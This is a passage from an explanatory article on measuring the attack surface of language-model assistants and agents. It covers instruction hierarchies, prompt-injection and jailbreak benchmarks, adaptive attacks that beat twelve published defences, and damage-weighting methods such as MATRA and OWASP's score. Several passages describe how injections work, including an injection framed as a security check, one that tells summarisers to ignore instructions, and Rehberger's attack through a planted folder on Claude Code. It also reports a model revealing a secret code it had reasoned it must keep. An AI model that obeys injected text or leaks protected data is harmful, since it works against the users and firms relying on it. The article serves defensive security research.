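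| Chat win rate against OpenAI's older model o1 | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The second row is the most informative because the attackers could learn from their failures. The researchers hired 127 people and paid a bounty for successful attacks, usually $510 divided among everyone who beat the same combination of model and task. The attackers averaged 33 attempts per task against the original model and 52 against the trained one, but succeeded much less often against the trained model.

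The perfect score in the third row is weaker evidence than it looks, because a fixed set of injections cannot show how the model performs against an attacker that learns. When the researchers trained an attacker model against the finished model, the attacker's success rate started low but rose during training.

The training did not help when system and developer messages conflicted, so the model did not learn one general ranking and apply it everywhere. The training also made the model somewhat worse to talk to, as its win rate and preference score fell. OpenAI lists these falls in a table headed "No capability regressions", although scores on difficult science and mathematics questions did hold steady.

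Removing the tasks against needless refusal raised robustness slightly, to 95.7 percent, but lowered the helpfulness score on safety-related conversations from 77.3 to 61.3 percent. A developer who tested only against attacks would therefore have chosen the less useful model.

### Twelve levels of privilege

Four ranks are too few for many organisations. A group chat may have administrators, moderators and ordinary members, and a coding agent may read instruction files from a company, a team and a project. An operating system can handle any number of accounts, but a model learns a fixed set of ranks in training.

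In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) labeled each instruction with a number for its privilege and told the model to follow the lower-numbered instruction when two conflict. Their 853 tasks have up to 12 privilege levels. In the coding tasks, for example, one instruction may require tabs for indentation while another with a different privilege requires spaces. None of the instructions is disguised as an attack.

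Of 13 models from early 2026, the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7 percent of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4 percent, although OpenAI had reported more than 99 percent for GPT-5 on tests with two levels. The scoring is strict, because a response that breaks a single winning instruction fails the whole task. A model that satisfied each of 13 instructions 93 percent of the time would pass only about 39 percent of tasks:

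$$0.93^{13} \approx 0.39$$

The models may therefore have resolved most of the individual conflicts correctly despite their low scores. Their sensitivity to notation is more troubling. When the researchers switched to a notation in which higher numbers take priority, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each lost about 8 percentage points on the coding tasks. The researchers also tried shifting the numbers by up to three without changing their order. This should have made no difference, but between 3.7 and 17.1 percent of results changed, depending on the model. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

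GPT-5.4 passed 15.5 percent of the coding tasks with reasoning turned off and 60.9 percent at high effort, but Zhang and colleagues doubt that more reasoning alone would solve the problem. An operating system compares two privilege numbers in a single step and gets the same result every time, whereas the model has to work out the comparison again for each response.

### Conflicts during tool use

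Instructions in tool results are harder for models to resist than instructions from users. In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. In some, a user asked the model to break a rule in the system message, while in others a tool result contained an instruction to depart from the user's request. They also built simulated coding, shopping and health-support agents, in which the model chose its own tool calls and each call could affect later ones. They planted the hostile instruction in text the model had to read to finish its task, such as a product description.

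Overall scores ranged from 32.9 to 97.8 percent. On average, models put the system message above the user in 84.6 percent of cases, but the user above the tool result in only 69.6 percent. Models with similar scores on conflicts with users can differ widely on conflicts with tool results. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7 percent on the former and 61.2 percent on the latter, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1 and 100 percent. The perfect score covers only four fixed ways of presenting the injected instruction, so it does not show what an attacker could achieve by repeatedly revising the text.

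How often models resisted an injected instruction depended heavily on its content. They resisted 80.3 percent of attempts to make them disclose information, but only 49.8 percent of attempts to change the format of the answer, for instance by switching languages. A model that ranked instructions purely by source would resist harmless and harmful instructions from a web page equally often. Some of the resistance may therefore come from separate training against harmful behaviour, a possibility that McCauley and colleagues say they cannot rule out.

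A system-message warning about tool results helped some models far more than others. With the most detailed warning, Grok 4.20 improved from 31.0 to 88.9 percent, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which started at almost the same level, reached only 35.2 percent.

Tool results do not always belong at the bottom of the ranking. A company might require its assistant to consult a permission checker and follow its decision, which arrives as a tool result. A document that merely claims to contain an official decision can arrive the same way. A fixed ranking by message type would give both the same privilege, so the company has to specify in the system message which tools have authority.

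### Errors in reasoning models

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can use it to see where the hierarchy fails. Kariyappa and Suh divide following the hierarchy into three stages: identifying the relevant instructions, deciding which one takes priority, and producing a response that follows the decision. They examined the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B-IT, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, treating it as evidence of what went wrong but not as a complete record.

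Longer conversations generally led to more violations. With no extra messages between the conflicting instructions, Qwen mostly identified both but chose the wrong one. With more harmless conversation in between, it more often overlooked the system message's rule.

In a separate test, the system message told Gemma to respond only in English, and the user later asked it to rewrite its previous answer in French. Gemma kept to English in 61.7 percent of cases after one intervening exchange and in none after eight, whereas an account on an ordinary computer does not lose its restrictions because a program has been running for a long time. Gemma still almost always answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly whether the user's message conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction.

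A model can also reason correctly and then fail to follow its reasoning. In one case, the system message contained a secret access code and forbade the model to reveal it. The user asked for the system instructions as pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. The model noted in its reasoning that the access code must stay secret, then included it in the pseudocode.

Because models detect conflicts better than they resolve them, the researchers had each model check its own draft and rewrite it if the draft broke a higher-ranked rule. This reduced violations of rules about format and wording by 81 to 99 percent, but increased the typical response time by 48 percent. The gains were smaller against attackers who adapted their messages. For GPT-5.3, the best result against these attackers came from a different check, which examined the input while the model was already answering and reduced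 successful attacks by 45 percent.

### Marking data inside the model

Labels written as tokens have to compete with everything else in the input. Some researchers therefore put the label into the numbers that represent each word. A language model begins by replacing every token with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that the layers can process. Tong Wu and colleagues proposed adding a second list that depends on the source. Bolliger and Jäger use this method, known as *instructional segment embeddings*, with five ranks. For a token $x_t$ from a source of rank $h_t$, the model receives

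$$E[x_t] = E_{\text{tok}}[x_t] + E_{\text{seg}}[h_t]$$

The word "forward" is then represented by slightly different numbers in the secretary's request than in a stranger's email. The model learns the added numbers during training.

*ASIDE* (2025) instead applies an *orthogonal rotation* to the embedding of every data token, which changes the vector's direction but not its length. In two dimensions, for example, a quarter turn changes $(3, 4)$ to $(-4, 3)$. If $R$ is the rotation, a token $x$ has the embedding $E[x]$ in an instruction and $R(E[x])$ in data. The rotation stays fixed throughout training, so later layers can use a token's embedding to distinguish instructions from data.

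Both methods have an advantage over delimiters in the text, because an attacker cannot change the role by typing a convincing imitation of a system message if the software assigns it according to where the text came from. But the model still has to be trained to use the label. When Bolliger and Jäger compared versions of their model with and without segment embeddings, they found the embeddings mainly changed how readily the model refused, rather than how accurately it resolved conflicts.

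Their training method made more difference. Ordinary preference training shows a model pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely, but treats all violations as equally serious. Bolliger and Jäger required a larger gap between the two responses when the violation was worse. If an instruction at rank $j$ wrongly overrides one at rank $i$, with 0 as the highest of $k$ ranks, the added margin is

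$$\delta(i, j) = \alpha\,(j - i)(k - 1 - i)$$

With five ranks and $\alpha = 0.3$, a tool result that overrides the platform's policy has a margin of $0.3 \times 4 \times 4 = 4.8$, and one that overrides the user has a margin of $0.3 \times 1 \times 1 = 0.3$. Training a Llama model with 8 billion weights using these margins improved average obedience across all ten pairs of ranks. The model also refused harmless requests half as often as one with ordinary preference training.

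To test whether a model separates instructions from data at all, Egor Zverev and colleagues proposed a simple measure in 2024. A tester takes a short extra request whose answer is easy to recognise, and puts it once among the instructions and once in the data. The score is

$$\frac{\text{requests followed as instructions but not as data}}{\text{requests followed as instructions}}$$

If a model follows 80 requests when they appear as instructions, and also follows 20 of those when they appear as data, it scores $60/80$, or 75 percent. The denominator leaves out requests that the model would not have followed anywhere, so failing to understand a request does not raise the score. The requests are harmless and undisguised, so a high score does not show that the model would resist an attacker. The measure also assumes that data should never direct the model, which is wrong when a user has asked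 an assistant to answer the mail.

### The comparison with SQL injection

The standard protection against SQL injection is the *parameterised query*. The program first sends the database a command with a gap in it, such as a search for the user whose name is in the gap. The database works out the structure of the command before it fills the gap with the visitor's text, so the text cannot add a command. If a visitor enters a command, the database searches for a user with that name.

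In an article comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, David C describes training a model to prioritise instructions, or marking which text is data, as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one. For example, a recruiter's system might ask a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve the application. The model has no step that locks in the recruiter's request before the candidate's text can affect the answer.

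David C prefers to compare the model to a *confused deputy*, a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit the damage instead of expecting a fix. As a warning about timing, David C notes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after the method was first described, because websites had come to depend on databases before most of them adopted the protection.

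Segment embeddings and ASIDE weaken one part of this argument, because a model that uses them receives instructions and data in different forms. But they do not provide the guarantee of a parameterised query, which prevents the database from running the visitor's text as a command. A model with rotated embeddings can still follow an instruction in the data, although it has learned to do so less often.

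### Whether a trained preference is a privilege

There is a reasonable case for calling these ranks privileges, because they depend on who supplied the text, they determine which instruction should take precedence, and training models to follow them makes attacks measurably harder. Operating system privileges are imperfect too, since flaws can let attackers gain authority they should not have. Both kinds of system also depend on correct labels. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Gets Root* that the software around a model can relabel untrusted text as a user's, so a model that obeys the hierarchy still obeys the attacker. An operating system that recorded the wrong account for a program would fail in much the same way.

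The case against treating an instruction hierarchy as privilege is that it works through the model's own behaviour, which the attacker is trying to change. Privilege on an ordinary computer limits what a program can do even after an attacker controls it. The hierarchy can also lose its effect as a conversation gets longer, and the model's response to it can depend on how the numbers for the ranks are written. Programmers do not expect an operating system's permission checks to depend on how a request is worded.

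The second view is the better guide for measuring an attack surface. In Manadhata and Wing's metric, a component's privilege determines how much damage an attacker can do with it. Training the office assistant to distrust email makes an injection less likely to succeed, but an attacker whose injection succeeds can still use every tool the assistant has. An engineer should therefore count the instruction hierarchy as an increase in the attacker's effort and leave the damage value of text from a stranger unchanged.

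## Testing how much effort each entry point costs an attacker

When Manadhata and colleagues measured mail servers, they estimated an attacker's effort from the access rights that each method requires. For a language model, this covers only part of the effort. Anyone who knows an address at the firm can email the office assistant, so access takes almost no effort, but an attacker still has to find wording that the model will obey. How hard that is depends on the model's weights, so testers have to measure it by attacking the model.

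Attackers also have to search for flaws in ordinary software, but Manadhata and Wing's metric doesn't include that effort. With a language model, safety training changes almost nothing except how hard the search is, so a measure of effort has to include it.

Every attacker needs their own login, but anyone can copy the wording of an attack. Once somebody posts a working jailbreak, other attackers have almost no searching to do until the developer responds.

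### Setting up a test

Testers need to specify the entry point, the attacker's goal and knowledge, and the number of attempts. For the office assistant, they might decide that the attacker can only send email, wants the assistant to forward the sales figures to an outside address, knows which model the firm uses, and may send 100 messages.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. An attacker with the model's weights can compute how a change to the input affects the output. A second kind of attacker sees only the probabilities the model gives to possible tokens, and a third sees only the finished reply. A stranger who emails the office assistant may not see the reply, but can test attacks beforehand on their own subscription to the same model.

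An attacker's knowledge of a system is separate from their access to it. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that audits AI agents before release. The system is allowed to read the agent's source code, but it must attack through a route open to an outsider, such as an uploaded file. A separate program checks whether the attack worked, so the result doesn't depend on the attacking system's own report.

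Liang and colleagues found that an attack's success depends greatly on the attacker. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tells the attacker where to put the injected text, handwritten attacks succeeded 41.5 percent of the time, an older automated attacker 52.7 percent, and AgentXploit, with up to 50 rounds of revision, 79.2 percent. They also collected 72 known vulnerabilities in agent software and made the attacker find the entry point. The token limit made a difference here. OpenAI's coding agent Codex exploited 38.4 percent of the vulnerabilities by default and 46.3 percent when it could use as many tokens as AgentXploit.

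### Success within k attempts

The *attack success rate* can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of targets that fall within a set number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With $p$ at 1 percent, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
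|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

An attacker who can retry and needs only one success can do well against a model that resists 99 percent of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes adaptive jailbreak tests in which the model gets credit at a budget of $n$ attempts only if it provides no unsafe help in any of them.

The formula also implies that a score of zero does not rule out a low success rate. If the true success rate were 1.5 percent, 200 independent attempts would all fail about one time in twenty.

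Real attempts are rarely independent. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 included an agent that operated a computer through its screen. Without extra safeguards, 17.8 percent of single attack attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, the success rate would reach 86 percent after ten, but Anthropic measured only 78.6 percent after 200, probably because some scenarios were much harder than others. Suppose each attempt succeeds 2 percent of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the other half. The average is 1 percent, as in the table, but 100 attempts would succeed in only 43 percent of scenarios, and more attempts could not raise that above 50 percent.

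The effort an attack takes also depends on the attacker. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, ran a public contest in November 2026. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8 percent of these broke a model's safeguards. If every message had the same chance, anyone who sent 200 would almost certainly have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 participants, about one in four, ever did. Some of the others probably gave up early, but skill must have played a part, and people who find a trick that works can use it again.

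The formula may also underestimate a persistent attacker's chance of success, because an attacker who studies each refusal and rewrites the message can make the tenth attempt more likely to succeed than the first. Testers should measure success at several values of $k$ instead of calculating it from the success rate at $k = 1$.

### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

The easiest way to test a model is to run a fixed set of attacks that worked on earlier models. Because every model faces the same attacks, the test is useful for checking whether an old weakness has returned. But a developer can train against those attacks, or similar ones, without making new attacks any harder to find. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker designs or adjusts the attack to target the particular defence under test.

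Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. They attacked in four ways. One used the model's internal gradients to work out which tokens to change. Another trained a language model to write attacks, rewarding it when they worked. A search program kept the most promising attacks and had a language model vary them. The fourth was a contest with more than 500 human participants. The researchers chose whichever automated method seemed most likely to beat each defence:

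| Defence | Method | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt tuned to resist jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | Every case tested |
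| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text with a separate detector | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

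Against fixed attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1 percent, and MetaSecAlign 2 percent.

The attack on Prompt Sandwiching shows why a reminder of the user's request does not help much. The injected text presented the attacker's steps as a security check that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. A model that focused on the user's request therefore had a reason to obey the attacker.

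Tests of MELON show how much an attacker gains from knowing how a defence works. MELON runs the model twice, the second time replacing the user's request with one to summarise the tool results from the first run. If the model makes the same tool call again, the call probably came from the injected text rather than the user. Without a description of the defence, the search program found attacks that happened to work only in the first run, and succeeded 76 percent of the time. When the researchers gave it a description, it soon added a sentence telling any system summarising the text to ignore the instructions, and its success rate rose to 95 percent.

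On a selected group of defences and scenarios, the search program succeeded 69 percent of the time. The human participants together succeeded in every case, though this does not mean that any one of them could have done so alone.

Nasr and colleagues allowed themselves large amounts of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how hard it was to defeat. Their results therefore refute the original claims but don't measure the attacker's effort. A filter that can be defeated by days of automated search may still stop a casual attacker, and the researchers recommend keeping detectors for that purpose. The percentages also can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers mostly used the tests from each defence's original paper.

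### Direct and tool-borne attacks in system cards

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called *system cards*. OpenAI separates direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the system or developer message, from indirect ones, which arrive in third-party content such as a web page or a tool result. The rates below are shares of attempts that succeeded:

| Model | Direct attacks | Tool-borne attacks |
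|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.21% | 4.20% |

The direct figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from an August update to its card, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) covers. The last two rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), as Bao Yilong reported for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn.

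For every model in the table, tool-borne attacks succeeded more often than direct ones, and for GPT-5.6 Sol they succeeded about 75 times as often. GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI gave to free users in October, has the highest tool-borne rate in the table. McCauley and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested user messages that conflicted with system messages and tool results that conflicted with user messages. The two columns involve different tasks and goals, so the entry point may not explain the whole difference, but an engineer who tested only the chat window would badly underestimate the risk from email.

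OpenAI produced these figures with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses to train its models. A model may learn to resist GPT-Red's attacks but remain weaker against other kinds. To reduce this risk, OpenAI includes attackers in its jailbreak tests that it did not use in training. It built its fixed jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, which partly explains those models' low scores. On a set of jailbreaks that ask for help with cyberattacks, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent.

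In an outside test of prompt injection, Gray Swan replayed 1,810 attacks from its contests in early 2026 and estimated the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at 8.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards on, and 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own rates would give 3.1 and 43.8 percent if the 15 attempts were independent. Astra therefore looks safer in OpenAI's test than in Gray Swan's, and Sol looks less safe. The two companies used different attacks in different scenarios, so both may have measured correctly, and no formula converts one result into the other.

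Anthropic's figures differ widely between settings for the same model. In VentureBeat's account, all 200 attack attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, while attacks on the screen-operating agent succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1 percent of the time, even with safeguards. For adaptive attacks on coding, with 200 attempts per scenario, Digital Applied (2026) gives a success rate of 0.41 percent for the newer Claude Fable 5 and 2.09 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. If 0.41 percent is the share of individual attempts that succeed, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has a 56 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The model is far safer if the figure is instead the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeds.

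Newer models are not always harder to attack. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which reviews the card for GPT-6.2, notes that OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance fall and changed the models' refusal boundaries in response. Gray Swan's tracker has results for GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon on the same test. A single jailbreak attempt got help with chemical weapons 1.4 percent of the time from Astra and 5.7 percent of the time from Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9 and 6.2 percent. These attacks came from users, so the results do not show how either model treats a hostile email.

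Many older tests no longer distinguish between good models. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models scored close to the maximum on the common robustness tests. Harder tests may still reveal weaknesses. In *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor describes its benchmark of long office tasks as the only one known to include successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has an interest in finding such attacks, but one working attack is enough to show that finding none on other benchmarks reflected the limits of those benchmarks.

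### A score of zero and the price of an attack

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an Auto Mode that replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic check. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic tested it against prompt injection in 72 scenarios, running each ten times, and no attack succeeded. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60 to 80 percent of a small number of attempts.

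Rehberger built a website that led the agent, while it was trying to summarise a page, to download and unpack a folder. The agent refused to run the program inside and wrote its own script instead. But it ran the script in that folder, which contained a file with the same name as a standard component, and the script loaded Rehberger's file. Because he didn't plant an order to do harm, a model that resists every hidden command in a test can still be open to this attack. The 720 failed attacks are some evidence about attacks of the same kind, but very little about kinds that nobody tried.

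When a test attack succeeds, the effort it took is an upper limit on what an attacker needs. A failed test sets no firm lower limit, because a cleverer attacker might succeed with less effort. As Nasr and colleagues put it, an evaluation can at most fail to prove that a defence is broken. Access rights are different because, if the check works, an attacker without a login cannot call the method at all.

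Low success rates still help, because an attacker must spend more time and risk discovery. How much they help depends on the entry point. A user who sends hundreds of jailbreaks from one account may lose the account, whereas a stranger can send one email to each of 10,000 firms. At a success rate of 0.21 percent, about 21 would work, and no firm would have seen more than one attempt.

The price of an attack is a closer measure of the effort in Manadhata and Wing's ratio than its success rate. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under the same conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each, and Grok's weakest area cost $24. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6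 Sol resisted every attack, and FAR.AI found no jailbreak that worked across requests for less than an estimated $14,000. That estimate is less certain than the $24 price, at which an attack is known to work, because it depends on what the testers tried, and one published jailbreak could reduce it to zero.

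## Weighting entry points by the damage they allow

Suppose the office assistant can only write summaries for the secretary, without links or images. A stranger who finds wording that it obeys can then make it produce a false summary, which is a nuisance. If the assistant can also send email, the same stranger may get the sales figures. Both versions can receive the same enormous number of possible emails, and injections may succeed equally often against both. An engineer has to weight each entry point by the harm an attacker could do through it to tell the two versions apart. That harm is the numerator of Manadhata and Wing's damage-effort ratio.

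### The confused deputy

On a mail server, the harm an attacker can do depends on the privilege of the method that reads the attacker's data. The office assistant reads everything with one model, so the engineer has to look at what that model can do after reading the attacker's data.

The term *confused deputy* comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. In the 1970s, customers who rented computer time from Tymshare could run a Fortran compiler from a system directory called SYSX. The compiler kept usage statistics in SYSX, so it had permission to write to any file there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the billing file, which was also in SYSX, and the compiler overwrote it. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did not keep its own permissions separate from the customer's.

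Injected text gains authority in the same way. A stranger who cannot send mail from the firm's account could still do so through the assistant, because the harness runs the assistant's tool calls with the firm's authority regardless of which text led to them.

A user can also exploit a deputy without injecting anything. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that answer questions by querying a company's databases in *Data Agents Under Attack*. Many of these assistants connect through one shared account that can read data most employees aren't allowed to see. An employee could ask for a guide to the tax tables with sample rows from each, and get personal records that the employee's own account cannot open.

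Damage therefore depends on the combination of an entry point and an action the model can take after reading text from it. A stranger's email can do little harm to an assistant with no tools, and a tool for sending email is fairly safe in an assistant that reads only its owner's requests.

### Scoring the office assistant

The following scores are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose an engineer gives editing the calendar a damage of 3 and sending email a damage of 5. Effort is 1 for incoming email and web pages, which strangers can write. It is 2 for shared documents, stored memory and tool descriptions, and 3 for the user message, because an attacker would need a staff login. The ratio for each entry point is the damage of the worst action the model could take, divided by the effort:

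| Entry point | Effort | With email sending (damage 5) | Without it (damage 3) | Without it, counting leaks through web requests (damage 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | 1 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Web page | 1 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Shared document | 2 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Stored memory | 2 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Tool description | 2 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| User message | 3 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
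| Total | | 19.17 | 11.50 | 15.33 |

Without the email tool, an attacker can still leak data through the assistant's web requests, as in ShadowLeak. If the engineer gives this leak a damage of 4, removing the tool cuts the total by only 20 percent, rather than the 40 percent it would seem to cut if the leak were ignored.

Some conclusions do not depend on the exact scores. Every entry point leads to the same actions here, so the highest damage score, $D_{\max}$, can be taken outside the sum:

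$$\text{total} = D_{\max} \times \left(1 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\right) \approx 3.83 \times D_{\max}$$

The effort scores are inside the brackets, so they affect the totals but not the percentage by which removing the email tool reduces them. That percentage depends only on the gap between the damage scores of the worst action and the next worst. If leaking data through a web request also had a damage score of 5, removing the email tool would not change the total. Incoming email and web pages stay at the top of the list as long as they take the least effort, whatever the damage scores are.

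The choice between removing the email tool and removing the web tool is less stable, because it depends on whether the engineer counts leaks through web requests. Removing the web tool eliminates web pages as an entry point and lowers the total to 14.17. Removing the email tool leaves 11.50 if the engineer overlooked those leaks and 15.33 if the engineer counted them. The engineer would therefore prefer to remove the email tool in the first case and the web tool in the second. Removing both tools leaves 8.50, the lowest total in either case.

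### MATRA and the OpenClaw case

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts from the harm and works backwards. The engineer lists the system's assets, such as databases and passwords. The system's owner then rates how bad it would be if each one leaked, was changed without permission or became unavailable. The ratings are low, moderate and high, where high means major disruption or losses, with a long recovery or no recovery at all.

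For each serious harm, the engineer draws an *attack tree*. The harm is at the root, and below it are the objectives an attacker must achieve, then the techniques for each objective, and finally the specific routes through this system. The engineer rates the likelihood of each route by comparing the attacker's skill with the skill required and allowing for existing protections. An attacker will choose the easiest route to an objective but has to achieve every objective, so the likelihood of the harm is

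$$L = \min_{\text{objectives}} \; \max_{\text{routes}} \; L(\text{route})$$

Likelihood and impact each count as 1, 2 or 3, and the risk is their product.

Van hamme and colleagues applied the method on paper to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands, edit files, browse the web and send messages. They imagined a developer who runs a booking website and uses OpenClaw to query its database and answer customers' emails. A malicious customer sends an email with hidden instructions in an attachment, hoping to get other customers' records. The attacker has to hijack the agent and also get the data out:

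| Protection | Hijacking the agent | Getting data out | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | High | High | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Commands run in a sandbox without network access | High | High | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Sandbox, approved email recipients and filtered replies | High | Low | 1 × 3 = 3 |

The sandbox blocks one way out but leaves two others open. The tool that sends email runs outside the sandbox, and the agent's reply can leak data through an image address, as in EchoLeak. The risk of a leak falls only when the developer closes these routes too. The rating for hijacking stays high throughout, because the agent has to read customers' emails to do its job.

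The method also covers accidents. If the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days, the agent might leave "unpaid" out of its database command and cancel paid bookings too. Van hamme and colleagues give this a risk of 6, which falls to 3 if the agent's database account is read-only. The developer then has to cancel the unpaid bookings some other way.

A score based only on the easiest route does not improve when a defender closes one of several equally easy routes, and it may underestimate the danger when several moderate routes interact. Van hamme and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the full list of routes alongside the single score.

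### How far a hijack spreads

Wang and colleagues measured damage by experiment. They ran 150 attempts to hijack each of four open-source data agents and recorded the *blast radius*, which is how far the unauthorised effects reached. Two of the agents show how much this can add to a success rate:

| Level | Furthest effect | DataInterpreter | DB-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 76.0% | 59.3% |
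| 1 | The current response | 6.7% | 10.7% |
| 2 | Later turns in the same session | 8.0% | 18.7% |
| 3 | The container or sandbox the agent runs in | 0.0% | 11.3% |
| 4 | The host computer, the network or files outside the workspace | 9.3% | 0.0% |

Attacks succeeded more often against DB-GPT (40.7 percent) than against DataInterpreter (24.0 percent), but none got out of DB-GPT's container, while more than a third of the successful attacks on DataInterpreter reached level 4. Some level 4 attacks on the agents set up scheduled tasks that kept repeating the attacker's commands. DataInterpreter often failed to connect to the database, so the low attack success rate against it is not a sign of good security.

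The scale measures how far an attack spreads, not how much harm it does. A single answer that reveals a taxpayer's records is only level 1 if nothing else changes, but it may be worse for the company than a stray file on the host computer. An engineer could use the blast radius to check whether a container works, and an impact rating like MATRA's to decide what needs protecting.

### OWASP's score for agents

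Security teams usually rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, has extended it to AI agents in *AIVSS Scoring System For OWASP Agentic AI Core Security Risks*. In version 0.8, from March 2026, the assessor starts with the CVSS score $C$ and rates the agent on ten factors, including autonomy, tools, memory and opacity. Each factor counts 0, 0.5 or 1, and $F$ is their sum. The final score is

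$$\left[\, C + (10 - C) \times \frac{F}{10} \times T \,\right] \times M$$

where $T$ depends on whether anyone has exploited the flaw and $M$ on the strength of existing protections. $T$ is 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and $M$ is 1 if protections are weak or absent.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant so that it gives inaccurate answers. The flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1, but the factors add up to 6.5, so the score becomes

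$$2.1 + 7.9 \times 0.65 \times 0.97 \approx 7.1$$

This moves the flaw from "low" to "high". OWASP concludes that the firm should restrict the agent rather than concentrate on patching the flaw. That is good advice for many agents, but in this example the factor for tools is 0. Much of the increase comes from properties that nearly every language model has, such as taking instructions in ordinary language and giving variable answers. The formula gives these properties the same weight as access to powerful tools, so it is a poor measure of damage.

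The formula also gives minor and severe flaws the same score, 10 before protections, when all ten factors and $T$ are 1. Even the strongest protections can reduce a score by only a third, a limit that OWASP describes as provisional.

OWASP warns assessors not to average the scores, because the step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. The same problem affects the office assistant's total of 19.17. The engineer can use the total to see which change makes a difference, but a system with half that total is not necessarily half as dangerous.

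### Grading jailbreaks of a chat model

When a chat model has no tools to misuse, the attacker is the user, and the damage is the help they get with something harmful. A jailbreak that produces a rude poem uses the same text box as one that produces working malware, so the weight has to depend on how much harm the answer could do.

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and combines four scores:

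| Score | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The answer takes the attacker further beyond existing tools |
| Breadth | The same technique works on more kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into a working attack takes less skill and effort |
| Discoverability | Attackers can find or obtain the technique more easily |

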